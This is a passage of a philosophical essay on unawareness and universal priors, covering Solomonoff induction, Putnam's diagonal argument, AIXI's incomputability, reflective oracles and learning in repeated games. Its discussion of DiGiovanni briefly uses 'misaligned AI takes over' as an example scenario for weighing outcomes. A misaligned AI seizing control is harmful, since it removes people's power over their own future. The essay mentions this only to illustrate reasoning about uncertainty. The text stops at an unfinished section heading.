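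De Canson proposes the refinement view, on which the space of all possibilities stays fixed and an agent's awareness grows when the agent learns to draw a new distinction within it. The person with the wrapped book starts with "novel", "poems" and "other", then hears of short stories and divides "other" into "short stories" and "other still". Lateral growth, which seemed to be the hard case, therefore has the same form as the division of poems into prose and verse. Catch-alls are also ordinary, since anyone who wonders whether it will rain already has the proposition "something other than rain". In the same way, Darwin could have divided "some mechanism other than pangenesis" into "a common cause" and the rest.

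The refinement view gives advocates of the completeness claim half of what they want. It implies that a fixed space is enough and that no later idea need fall outside it, and the universal class could serve as that space, at least for computable hypotheses. But awareness still grows on this view, because it depends on which distinctions an agent can draw, and an agent with a complete space may be able to draw hardly any. An agent could give weight to every program and still have only two propositions about heredity.

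The two proposals also complement each other. The universal prior provides a rule that the refinement view lacks for dividing the probability of "other" when the agent draws a new distinction within it, because each part receives the total weight of the programs that belong to it. To apply this rule, the agent must know which programs belong to which part. De Canson acknowledges that orthodox Bayesianism requires agents to recognise all the logical relations between their propositions and that real agents don't, but treats this as an old difficulty, the problem of logical omniscience, which awareness growth does not make worse. That may be a fair defence of orthodox Bayesianism, but for a universal prior it concedes nearly everything at issue, because whether a given program describes heredity by common cause depends on what the program computes, and no bounded agent can check this for every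 program.

### Coarse descriptions of possible worlds

Even the hypotheses an agent has thought of may be too vague to use. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues this about people who want to do the most good for everyone, however far away in space or time. Such people conceive only of descriptions that each cover a huge number of possible worlds, and an action may be much better in some of those worlds than in others.

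One of DiGiovanni's examples is the description "misaligned AI takes over", which covers both worlds in which the AI leaves humans nothing and worlds in which it leaves them 1% of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to prefer weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for these two cases to weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If a plan did one unit of good in the first case and one unit of harm in the second (invented values), its expected value would be +0.6 or −0.6, depending on the weights. DiGiovanni would call one plan better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every reasonable choice of weights, and thinks this hardly ever happens for the long-term effects of our actions.

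The catch-all, which covers the hypotheses people haven't thought of, adds to the problem. When people think of a new one, they learn something about the rest, but they can't work out what without knowing how likely they were to think of it. People notice possibilities that interest them, that their friends discuss, or that justify doing something. Darwin's sample may have been biased too, because he learned much of what he knew about heredity from breeders, who naturally talk about what a sire passes on to its young.

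DiGiovanni raises two objections to avoiding the catch-all by sorting all possible worlds into exhaustive categories: the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features (ten yes-or-no features give 1,024), and each category remains vague enough to need a catch-all of its own. This is a practical problem for the refinement view, because an agent can have an exhaustive set of propositions and still be unable to say what follows from any of them.

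The difficulty mostly disappears for an ideal agent with a universal prior, because its hypotheses are complete programs, and each has an exact weight once one has chosen a universal machine. But DiGiovanni is writing about agents who think in descriptions and have no access to those weights.

*A case for ignoring unawareness*, a reply written for an essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument, accepts that neither Occam's razor nor, apparently, Solomonoff's method singles out one prior, and recommends choosing one on practical grounds. If a box holds 100 balls, each red or blue, and the first 99 are red, someone who favours simple rules will be more than 99% confident that the last ball is red. Someone who began by treating all 2^100 colourings as equally likely will still be at 50%, because under that prior the other balls provide no evidence about the last one. The essay finds no purely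 logical reason to prefer either prior, but concludes that one may as well act on the first because only it makes observation useful.

The same essay then applies this reasoning to actions, assuming that the difference in value between two randomly chosen actions is usually small, roughly within the range of what one person might experience. Speculative arguments about enormous effects then barely change the estimate, while solid evidence, such as that for malaria nets, changes it a lot. This would make decisions easier, but it assumes an answer to the question DiGiovanni's readers care about, which is whether our actions have enormous effects in the distant future. The practical argument is much stronger in the case of the balls, because a person who adopts the simplicity prior can then look at the last ball.

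### What a universal prior could have done for Darwin

An ideal agent with Darwin's observations would have given common-cause heredity some weight before anyone had formulated it, and its forecasts would have reflected that weight. Darwin himself could have used only the formula, which would have given him a reason not to be confident in pangenesis, but he had already called that theory provisional.

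A simplicity prior could have helped Darwin more in 1875, when Galton's essay arrived. He could have added the new theory as the agent that learned of general relativity in 1915 did. Galton's theory might well have been shorter than pangenesis, since it doesn't need a process by which every organ sends particles to the reproductive system. But Darwin accepted reports that acquired changes pass to offspring, including a well-known case of guinea pigs that seemed to inherit epilepsy their parents had developed after injuries. Pangenesis explains such reports easily, while Galton doubted the evidence and had to treat any genuine cases as rare exceptions. If Galton's theory was 40 bits shorter but lost 60 bits on these reports (again, the numbers are invented), Darwin would have been right to prefer pangenesis by about a million to one. The outcome depended on whether the reports were sound,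 which Darwin could not have learned from a prior over theories of heredity.

To compare the theories, Darwin would first have had to describe Galton's, and he had just told Galton that he could not understand it.

Darwin could have applied a preference for short descriptions before 1875, without computing anything, by leaving out parts of his own theory and checking whether the rest still fit the facts. Pangenesis without the gemmules' journey from the body to the reproductive organs is close to Galton's theory. But Darwin would have had to notice an assumption before he could leave it out, and if Stanford is right, he took it for granted that something in the parent's body causes the child to resemble the parent.

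## A sequence built to defeat any computable predictor

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that for every predictor a computer can run, some other program produces a sequence that the predictor will never learn, however much of the sequence it is given. A machine that worked through hypotheses in order would therefore still miss some patterns, even with unlimited time and without the habit of thought that may have led Darwin to miss common-cause heredity.

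Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine and set out to show that no such machine can exist.

### Laplace's rule and the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0

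We can try the argument on a simple predictor, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If k of the first n symbols were 1s, the rule assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next symbol being a 1. Bayes's rule gives the same probability for a coin of unknown bias if every bias is equally likely at the start. Hutter recounts that Laplace believed the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days since the creation, and so put the probability that it would not rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.

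Now an opponent chooses each symbol after seeing the rule's forecast. The opponent always picks a symbol to which the rule gives a probability of at most 1/2, and picks 1 if there is a tie.

| Round | Probability of a 1 | Symbol supplied | Probability the rule gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

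The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Most people would spot the pattern after a few symbols, but the rule's forecasts only approach 1/2, which is the correct frequency of 1s but useless for predicting the next symbol. After 100 symbols the rule has lost about 103 bits, three more than a constant forecast of 1/2 would have lost.

The rule fails because all its hypotheses are coins with a fixed bias, so alternation has zero weight, like the trickster's rule. An obvious repair gives half the weight to "1, 0, 1, 0 forever" and leaves the other half to Laplace's rule. The patched predictor learns the alternation quickly, but the opponent can start again with a new sequence. The predictor's first forecast gives a 1 probability 3/4, so the opponent supplies a 0, which eliminates the new hypothesis. The forecasts then follow Laplace's rule, and the sequence runs 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which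 is the old alternation after two extra symbols. One could patch the predictor against this sequence too, but the opponent would find another.

### The general theorem

Putnam wanted a learning machine to meet two conditions. It should learn every computable pattern, so that if a program generates the symbols, the machine's probability for the correct next symbol eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there. It should also be computable, or it would not be a machine. (His own version of this condition was slightly weaker, but the proof is simpler in this form.)

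No predictor meets both conditions. Take any computable predictor p and build a sequence D one symbol at a time. At each step, run p on the symbols so far and supply a symbol to which p gives at most 1/2, choosing 1 in a tie. Since p is computable, so is D, because a program for D needs only p itself and a few lines that do the opposite of what p forecasts. But p's probability for the correct next symbol never rises above 1/2, so p never learns D. (If a program can only approximate p's probabilities, it cannot always recognise a tie. It can then settle for a symbol whose probability is certainly below 0.51, and p still never learns the sequence.)

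The same proof shows that every computable prior gives some computable sequence a weight of exactly zero. Because p gives each symbol of D a probability of at most 1/2, it gives the first t symbols together a probability of at most 2^-t. If p were a mixture in which D had weight w, this probability could never fall below w. So w cannot be one in a million, since 2^-20 is already smaller, and a longer stretch of D rules out any other positive weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use this result to show that the universal mixture is not computable, since it gives every computable sequence a positive weight.

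D need not be very complicated, because its description is only slightly longer than p's. If p takes 10,000 bits to describe, an ideal agent would learn D with a total log loss of not much more than 10,000 bits.

Putnam's own example of a computable pattern was a law that objects in prime-numbered positions are red, and he held that scientists' existing methods could establish such a law. Carnap answered that no physicist would take it seriously. He wanted to consider only laws under which each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. Putnam seems right about what scientists could establish. Even under Carnap's restriction, Laplace's rule would still fail on an alternating sequence, because each symbol there depends only on the previous one. For a more sophisticated predictor, though, D might be a pattern that nobody would ever have a reason to care about.

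### Putnam's own way out

Putnam thought that scientists escape the theorem because they do not work from a fixed formula. In the method he recommended, people propose hypotheses over time and predict with the earliest one that still fits all the data. If the true hypothesis is the fiftieth proposal, every earlier proposal that makes different predictions will eventually fail, and all predictions after that will be correct.

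Putnam's method works only if somebody proposes the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg points out that a program cannot supply the proposals, because any program that lists all the computable hypotheses also lists defective ones that at some point stop giving predictions. If human inventiveness supplies them instead, a Bayesian can also add each new hypothesis when it arrives, like the agent that learned of general relativity in 1915. Putnam's method therefore has no advantage over Carnap's. Both depend on something outside the method for awareness growth, and nobody knows whether human inventiveness can produce all the computable hypotheses without the defective ones.

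### Programs that may never finish

Solomonoff and Levin partly avoided this problem by admitting the defective hypotheses. Programs that turn whole numbers into whole numbers illustrate why this helps. If a program could list all those that always finish, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, then one could write another program, g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, which always finishes but differs from every program on the list. So no program can produce such a list.

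If the list also includes programs that run forever on some inputs, g can be on it, say as number 7. Its definition then requires g(7) = g(7) + 1, which is a contradiction only if g(7) has a value. But g runs forever on input 7, so there is no contradiction.

Levin's class also includes hypotheses whose programs may stop printing, which allows the mixture to belong to its own class. The mixture's probability for a string x is semi-computable, meaning that running more and more programs gives estimates that approach it from below and never go down.

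At first sight, this blocks Putnam's construction. To choose the next symbol of D, a program must establish that the mixture gives that symbol a probability of at most 1/2. Estimates from below can show that a probability exceeds 1/2, but they can never show that it doesn't.

### Why the predictions are harder to approximate

But an agent needs the probability of the next symbol, which is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). As more programs are found, the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) never fall, but their ratio can move in either direction. Suppose the programs found so far contribute 0.010 to M(x) and 0.008 to M(x1), so the forecast for a 1 is 80%. A new program that prints x followed by a 0 adds 0.006 to M(x) only, and the forecast falls to 50%. Another program then adds 0.008 to both, and the forecast rises to 67%.

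Leike and Hutter proved that no procedure can approach the mixture's forecasts from below. They consider a hypothesis that copies those forecasts for every odd-numbered symbol and assigns probability 1 to each even-numbered symbol repeating the one before. If such a procedure existed, the forecasts would be semi-computable and the hypothesis would be in the class, so the mixture's total loss on any sequence could exceed the hypothesis's by only a limited amount. But an earlier theorem provides a sequence made of pairs of repeated symbols on which the mixture's probability for the repeated symbol falls short of 1 by a fixed margin infinitely often. The mixture's extra losses on that sequence add up without limit, which contradicts the bound.

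Sterkenburg has a shorter proof, closer to Putnam's, which again assumes that a program can approach the forecasts from below. The sequence starts with 1s and continues with them until the program confirms that the probability of another 1 has passed 1/2. A 0 comes next, and then the procedure repeats. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable, and the mixture learns every computable sequence. The whole sequence is therefore computable, and the mixture should learn it. But it can't, because it gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2.

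The forecasts are therefore only limit-computable. A program can print a series of estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but the estimates may go up and down, and nobody can tell how close the latest one is. Leike and Hutter show that rescaling the mixture so that its forecasts add up to one still leaves it only limit-computable. Instead removing the contributions of all programs that stop printing gives a result that, for some universal machines, is not even limit-computable.

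Sterkenburg also considers widening the class to include every limit-computable predictor. Putnam's construction still works if it can use a hypothetical device that determines whether any program will ever stop, and it also works at each higher level of uncomputability.

An agent that has to act cannot wait forever for an estimate to settle, so it needs a rule for when to stop and use the latest one. If a program can follow that rule, the agent as a whole is a computable predictor, and Putnam's theorem applies to it.

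### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of universal priors rely on two incompatible replies. One reply concerns the choice of universal machine, which changes description lengths and therefore the prior's weights. After ten zeros, one machine's prior may favour another zero while a stranger machine's prior favours a one. Defenders reply that such differences disappear as data accumulate. Any two universal priors agree on which events have probability zero, so a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that their forecasts almost surely converge.

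Defenders also answer the complaint that nobody can compute a universal prior. They point out that one can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

But any approximation that an agent can use is a computable predictor, so it gives zero weight to the sequence built to defeat it. A different approximation may give that sequence positive weight. The two then assign probability zero to different events, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

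Laplace's rule and its patched version illustrate this. Both count as approximations to a universal prior, since Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor is one for some choice of universal machine and time limit. Suppose both predictors are given a sequence that keeps alternating 1, 0, 1, 0. After twenty symbols, the patched predictor gives the alternation a probability of more than 99.9999%, while Laplace's rule still gives about 1/2 for each symbol and zero for the alternation lasting forever. Their disagreement grows as the alternation continues. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which implies that whenever one predictor gives positive probability to something that another gives zero, it also gives positive probability to this kind of polarization. The patched predictor gave this polarization a probability of 1/2 before the first symbol.

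Requiring all acceptable approximations to assign probability zero to the same events would make them all exclude the same computable patterns in advance, because each has to assign zero to some computable sequence. The universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. Neth also doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. This doubt counts against the reply that the universal prior is the agent's real prior and the approximations are only tools for calculating with it.

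Neth's argument removes the guarantee that approximations will converge, but it doesn't show that they will diverge. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a list by the computer engineer Wei Dai, suggests that most finite approximations above a certain capacity will do well on most problems. That may be true, but one would have to show it for particular approximations and problems.

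### Patterns that no agent can cover

So every agent anyone could build has computable patterns it will never learn. The theorem puts no limit on computing time, and an agent with a deadline will miss many more. Increasing the agent's time budget each round doesn't avoid this, because the agent is still a program. Adding a routine that invents new hypotheses doesn't avoid it either. If the routine is a program, the agent and the routine together are one computable predictor, with its own D.

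Unlike the physician who had never thought of a virus, an agent might be able to describe D in a sentence, as anyone who knows Putnam's proof can. It could conceive of D in that sense while its forecasts never took D into account. If it changed its forecasts to allow for D, it would become a different predictor, and some other sequence would defeat it.

Nature is also unlikely to produce the opposite of whatever an agent forecasts. An opponent with a copy of the agent's program could do so, although such an opponent may lie outside the agent's hypothesis class.

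Defenders of the universal prior regard incomputability as necessary for completeness. If every predictor that learns all computable patterns must be uncomputable, this is hardly a fault of the universal mixture in particular. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka made this point about optimal strategies in general in 1965. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that the prior, although incomputable, could serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard'" for systems that learn from data.

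Sterkenburg is not persuaded, because if incomputability is acceptable, a plain mixture of all computable hypotheses would do, without the defective ones. Solomonoff and Levin's approach included the defective hypotheses to come closer to computability, but it did not come close enough to yield a usable method. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists. The incomputable ideal also offers little guidance as a gold standard, beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, because every computable approximation loses the ability to learn all computable patterns, which made the ideal attractive.

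This seems correct as a verdict on methods. But the completeness claim is about what the class contains. Putnam's theorem does not refute that claim for an ideal agent in a computable world, because such an agent gives D a positive weight, whichever computable predictor D was built to defeat.

### A box that solves the halting problem

The world might not be computable. Hutter thinks one can safely ignore this possibility, because discovering a physical system that no program could imitate would overturn a basic and widely accepted thesis about computation. Sterkenburg finds the assumption that the world is computable hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knew, was not subject to the same computational restrictions as statisticians.

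Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines aliens who come to Earth to sell black boxes. They claim that each box solves the halting problem, meaning it can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can do this. The aliens provide a free sample that answers one question an hour, and scientists test it in every way they can think of without finding a mistake. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a universal prior, which gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem. It attributes all the correct answers to chance and forbids the sale.

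The AI's behaviour in this story does not really follow from its prior. It can forecast the tests without the hypothesis that the box solves the halting problem. A commenter on Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes a computable strategy that would do just as well. The AI would assume that the programs the box labels endless will never stop, and give every other program a small chance of stopping at each step. Because a program can follow this strategy by reading the box's answers, the strategy has a positive weight in the mixture, and each successful test raises that weight.

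Hutter makes the point more generally. The bound on the mixture's extra loss holds on every sequence, so even in an uncomputable world the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about the predictor's description length. Consider a coin whose probability of heads is a number that no program can compute. The true hypothesis has zero weight in the mixture, but Laplace's rule is computable and its forecasts approach the right probability. Over a million tosses of a nearly fair coin, the rule loses about 10 bits more than someone who knew the exact bias. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe (an invented figure), the mixture loses at most about 110 bits more than that person.

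A comment on the LessWrong post *Polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* describes what looks like a harder case. Aliens sell a sheet of paper that supposedly lists the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program will stop. These digits have no pattern that a program could exploit. The commenter argues that however many of them people verify, the universal prior will give the next one only a 50% chance of being correct. This seems wrong for an agent that has read the sheet, because a short program can predict that each newly verified digit will match the one on the paper. Every match doubles that program's weight relative to a hypothesis that treats the verified digits as fresh coin tosses.

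So the AI could forecast every test correctly and still be unable to give the aliens' explanation any weight. This is a counterexample to the completeness claim as it stands, because the people in the story have conceived of a hypothesis outside the universal class. How much this matters depends partly on how the explanation could be tested. Finney (2005), replying to Dai on the same mailing list, asked how well anyone could test such a box, since it might contain only an unexpectedly efficient ordinary algorithm. Any finite number of correct answers could come from some computable device. Dai's later list also leaves open whether an agent with a universal prior might be good enough in practice without having what people would consider correct beliefs.

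A richer class of hypotheses would not solve the problem. A prior based on machines that can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs gives zero weight to a box that solves the halting problem for those machines. Dai had earlier suggested measuring simplicity by the length of an object's description in set theory, a language that can express most of mathematics. Many uncomputable objects would then have positive weight. But a box that could decide the truth of every statement in set theory would have no finite description in that language, so its weight would be zero.

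## An opponent as powerful as the agent itself

No program can compute what an ideal agent with a universal prior will do, just as no program can compute the answers of the aliens' box. If two such agents meet, each may therefore be missing from the other's hypothesis class.

Matching pennies is a simple game for checking this. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. The first wins the round if the pennies match, and the second wins if they differ. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by switching alone. The only one in this game is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

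Suppose the players repeat the game forever and neither knows how the other chooses. An obvious hypothesis for each is "my opponent reasons as I do". Vizzini considers it in *The Princess Bride* when he tries to guess which of two cups Westley has poisoned. If a universal prior gives this hypothesis zero weight, the completeness claim fails for a much more ordinary hypothesis than that of an alien device.

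### Two players who use Laplace's rule

The difficulty arises even with simple players. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) describe two players who each believe that the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias. If both start by treating every bias as equally likely, each forecasts with Laplace's rule and then plays whichever side has the better chance of winning, so neither is tossing a coin as the other believes.

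If both players play heads whenever the rule gives exactly 1/2, the first produces 3 heads, 7 tails, 11 heads, 15 tails and so on, while the second produces 1 head, 5 tails, 9 heads, 13 tails and so on. Each run is four longer than that player's previous one. Anybody watching would notice the pattern, but both players give it zero weight. Adding it to their classes would not help for long, because players who expected these runs would exploit them and so stop producing them.

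### The grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) covers players who do not have this problem. Each player knows their own payoffs, has beliefs about the opponent's strategy, and plays a best response to those beliefs. The beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent actually uses. The paper proves that if both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict the course of the game accurately and play, at least approximately, a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

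A class of strategies that meets this condition is hard to find, because a best response to beliefs about the class must itself belong to the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example that works. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The example's class contains the strategy "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever" for every t, along with the version that has no time limit. For any prior over this class, some strategy in the class is a best response. But adding tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, can put the best response outside the class. Leike and colleagues regard this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the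 environment it reasons about.

### Why the universal class leaves the opponent out

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, extends Solomonoff's prior from prediction to action. Its hypotheses are environments, which receive the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. In matching pennies, the environment consists of the rules and the opponent. AIXI assigns a weight to every environment whose probabilities a program can at least approach from below, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

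Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute such an agent's policy. If one could, another program could run a reward machine that gives no reward while the agent follows the policy, and full reward forever once the agent deviates. This machine is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the agent's mixture. As the agent keeps receiving no reward, its expected reward eventually falls below w times the full reward. But the machine has fitted every observation so far, so its weight is still at least w, and deviating is worth at least w times the full reward. An optimal agent would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

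The opponent is still excluded if the class also admits environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. An agent that always settles on one move gives that move probability 1 and the other 0. If a program could approximate these probabilities from below, it could compute the move by waiting until one estimate passed 1/2, but the agent's policy is not computable.

The universal mixture belongs to the class. An agent can therefore give weight to the hypothesis that a universal mixture generates its observations, but not to the hypothesis that an opponent picks the best action according to one. To pick the best action, the opponent must compare the actions' values, and if two values are exactly equal, there may be no finite calculation that reveals the tie. Partly for this reason, Leike and Hutter find that AIXI by default is not even limit-computable. An agent that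 settles for nearly optimal actions can be limit-computable if one defines expected reward so that rewards still count when the environment might stop.

### A device that answers questions about itself

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) illustrate the problem with two programs that play matching pennies, each with unlimited computing power and a copy of the other's code. If each runs the other to learn its move, each ends up running a copy of itself, and neither ever plays. A device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs doesn't help, because programs that can consult it are no longer ordinary.

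Their solution gives all programs access to one reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can be asked whether a certain program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, even if that program consults the oracle itself. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

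The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If r is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle should then always answer yes, which would make r equal to 1.
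- If r is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle should then always answer no, which would make r equal to 0.
- If r is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. The same thing happens in matching pennies when each player asks whether the other is more likely than not to play heads. The first player copies the forecast and the second does the opposite, so the answers are consistent only if both play heads half the time. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose actions this way play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle leads them to play it.

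### A class that contains its own optimal agents

These agents already know what game they are in and who is playing. Leike and colleagues use the same device for agents that have to learn. Their class consists of all environments that a program can compute with the help of one fixed reflective oracle, so it includes every computable environment. Some programs may never produce an output, but the oracle assigns their missing probability to definite outcomes, so every hypothesis gives complete forecasts.

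The mixture over this class belongs to the class, because a program can compute it by consulting the oracle. A program can also find the best action. Suppose that two actions have expected rewards V(a) and V(b), on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. Values of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action a. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, but then either action is optimal. The agent never has to detect the tie, which was a main obstacle for AIXI.

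The optimal agent is therefore also a program that consults the oracle, and an environment containing such an agent has positive weight. The class now includes the hypothesis that the agent's opponent reasons as the agent does. Putnam's diagonal argument no longer produces a contradiction, because a program that tries to oppose the oracle's forecast of its own behaviour ends up randomizing. The class still excludes some opponents, because every environment also has an optimal policy that never randomizes, and Leike and colleagues note that such policies typically lie outside the class.

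They also show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their procedure lists all possible questions and, at stage k, answers the first k of them to a precision of 2^-k. It runs each program for k steps to check whether the answers are consistent. If it can't extend its earlier answers consistently, it changes them, but every answer eventually stops changing.

### Known and unknown games

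In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) returned to Kalai and Lehrer's original question, which the 2016 paper had not answered with a full proof. They prove that if agents know which repeated game they are in and have suitable priors over the oracle's class, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, agents who care almost only about the current round end up playing heads about half the time.

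Foster and Young had proved a result that seems to rule this out. In their version of the game, the players win ice cream, milk shakes and other treats, and neither knows how much the other likes them. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If the values the players place on the treats are drawn from a continuous range, the probability of an exact tie is zero. Both players then choose heads or tails without randomizing, and in almost every round at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

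Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle has enough influence over the forecasts to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection, but it also shows that the players toss fair coins because the oracle they share has balanced their beliefs perfectly.

If the agents do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues construct priors under which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could win more by switching to tails. Its prior gives positive weight to the correct hypothesis about its situation, but that hypothesis never affects what it does, because the prior also gives a high probability to never receiving any reward again if it deviates.

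Both papers avoid this with Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis with probability proportional to its current weight, acts on it for a while, and then draws again. This makes the agent explore enough that, in any computable game, the probability that its strategy is nearly a best response approaches 1.

Wyeth and colleagues write that these agents start out "not even aware that their opponents exist", although the agents' priors give weight to environments that contain opponents. Both descriptions are fair, because an environment program can contain an opponent without any part of the program being labeled as the opponent.

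### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts how the world will respond to its actions, but treats its own choice of actions as outside that world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead give agents hypotheses about the whole universe, including the agent itself, so the agents predict their own actions along with their observations. Reflective oracles again ensure that the true universe is in the hypothesis class. An earlier proposal for a self-predicting version of AIXI assumed that the agent's policy belongs to its own class, and Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class for which this is true.

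Self-prediction affects how much weight an agent gives to the hypothesis "my opponent reasons as I do". Suppose an agent's program takes 10,000 bits. A universe with two unrelated agents then takes at least about 20,000 bits to describe, while a universe with two copies of one agent takes little more than 10,000, because the universe's program can use the same code twice. A simplicity prior therefore favours universes with similar agents, as Meulemans and colleagues prove in a more general form.

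It can also affect what the agents do. If an agent in a prisoner's dilemma believes its opponent is a copy of itself, it may cooperate because its own cooperation is evidence that the opponent will cooperate too. The agents then converge to a different kind of equilibrium, in which each does the best it can given beliefs that link its own choice to those of others. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way.

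### Unawareness or misspecification

Statisticians call a model misspecified if it leaves out the true hypothesis. AIXI's hypothesis class is misspecified whenever its opponent is another AIXI, but it can still predict accurately. If two such agents settle into defecting in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, the short program "always defects" predicts every move correctly, and neither agent needs a hypothesis about why the other defects.

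In matching pennies, the two agents cannot both predict so well. Suppose both care only about the current round and never randomize. An agent that gave the other's actual move a probability above 1/2 would win the round, the first by matching that move and the second by avoiding it. They cannot both win, so in every round at least one of them gives the other's move a probability of at most 1/2 and loses at least one bit. After 1,000 rounds, they have lost at least 1,000 bits between them. But if each had the other in its class with a description length of 300 bits, their combined losses could never exceed 600 bits. So at least one agent's class must leave out the other agent, and enlarging the class cannot change this as long as neither randomizes.

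The bound that Sterkenburg proves for every sequence still ensures that neither agent loses many more bits than a forecaster who always says fifty-fifty. That is a weak guarantee against an opponent whose every move follows from a rule, although that rule is no easier to compute than the agent's own.

AIXI can give weight only to complete environments, and none of them describes this opponent exactly. A defender of the completeness claim could point out that the class contains many imitations of the opponent, such as "a universal agent that stops calculating after a million steps", and that some might predict well for a long time. But a person who thinks "my opponent reasons as I do" doesn't mean any particular imitation, and can think this without being able to work out the opponent's moves. "Misspecification" describes what AIXI's designers did, since they could have known what they were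 leaving out. For the agent, the result is the same as unawareness, because no evidence can give the missing hypothesis any weight.

The completeness claim is therefore false of the standard universal class. The reflective class does contain the missing hypothesis, but only if the opponent consults the same oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. Suppose two drivers meet on a road without rules and are safe only if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle makes both keep left, and another makes both keep right. If the drivers rely on different oracles, they may crash even though each is certain of what the other will do. Afterwards, a driver could easily explain that the other reasoned the same way but with a different oracle, yet that hypothesis may have had no weight in either driver's prior.

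## A random-looking stream with a short cause

AIXI's opponent was not in the standard hypothesis class. But a hypothesis can be in the class, have a short description and run quickly, and still be impossible for any agent that could exist to find.

A cryptographic generator turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long stream of bits that looks like coin flips. One method is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. JAX, a programming library for machine learning, makes its random numbers this way (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026).

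Suppose an agent observes a million bits from a generator that has a 128-bit seed and a 1,000-bit program (an invented figure). A program that includes the seed takes about 1,128 bits and predicts every bit of the stream correctly, so an ideal agent's total log loss is at most about 1,128 bits.

The main alternative to the correct program is the hypothesis of a fair coin. If that hypothesis takes 10 bits to describe, its initial weight is 2^1118 times that of the correct program, but each symbol halves this ratio. The two weights are equal after 1,118 symbols, and ten symbols later the odds favor the correct program by about 1,000 to one. So the ideal agent guesses for the first 1,100 symbols or so, and within a few dozen more it is nearly certain of each one.

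Even if an agent with a real computer knew the generator, trying all 2^128 seeds at 10^18 seeds a second would take about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. If the generator is secure, no feasible method does much better, and the agent loses about one bit on every symbol, or about a million bits in all.

### What "secure" assumes

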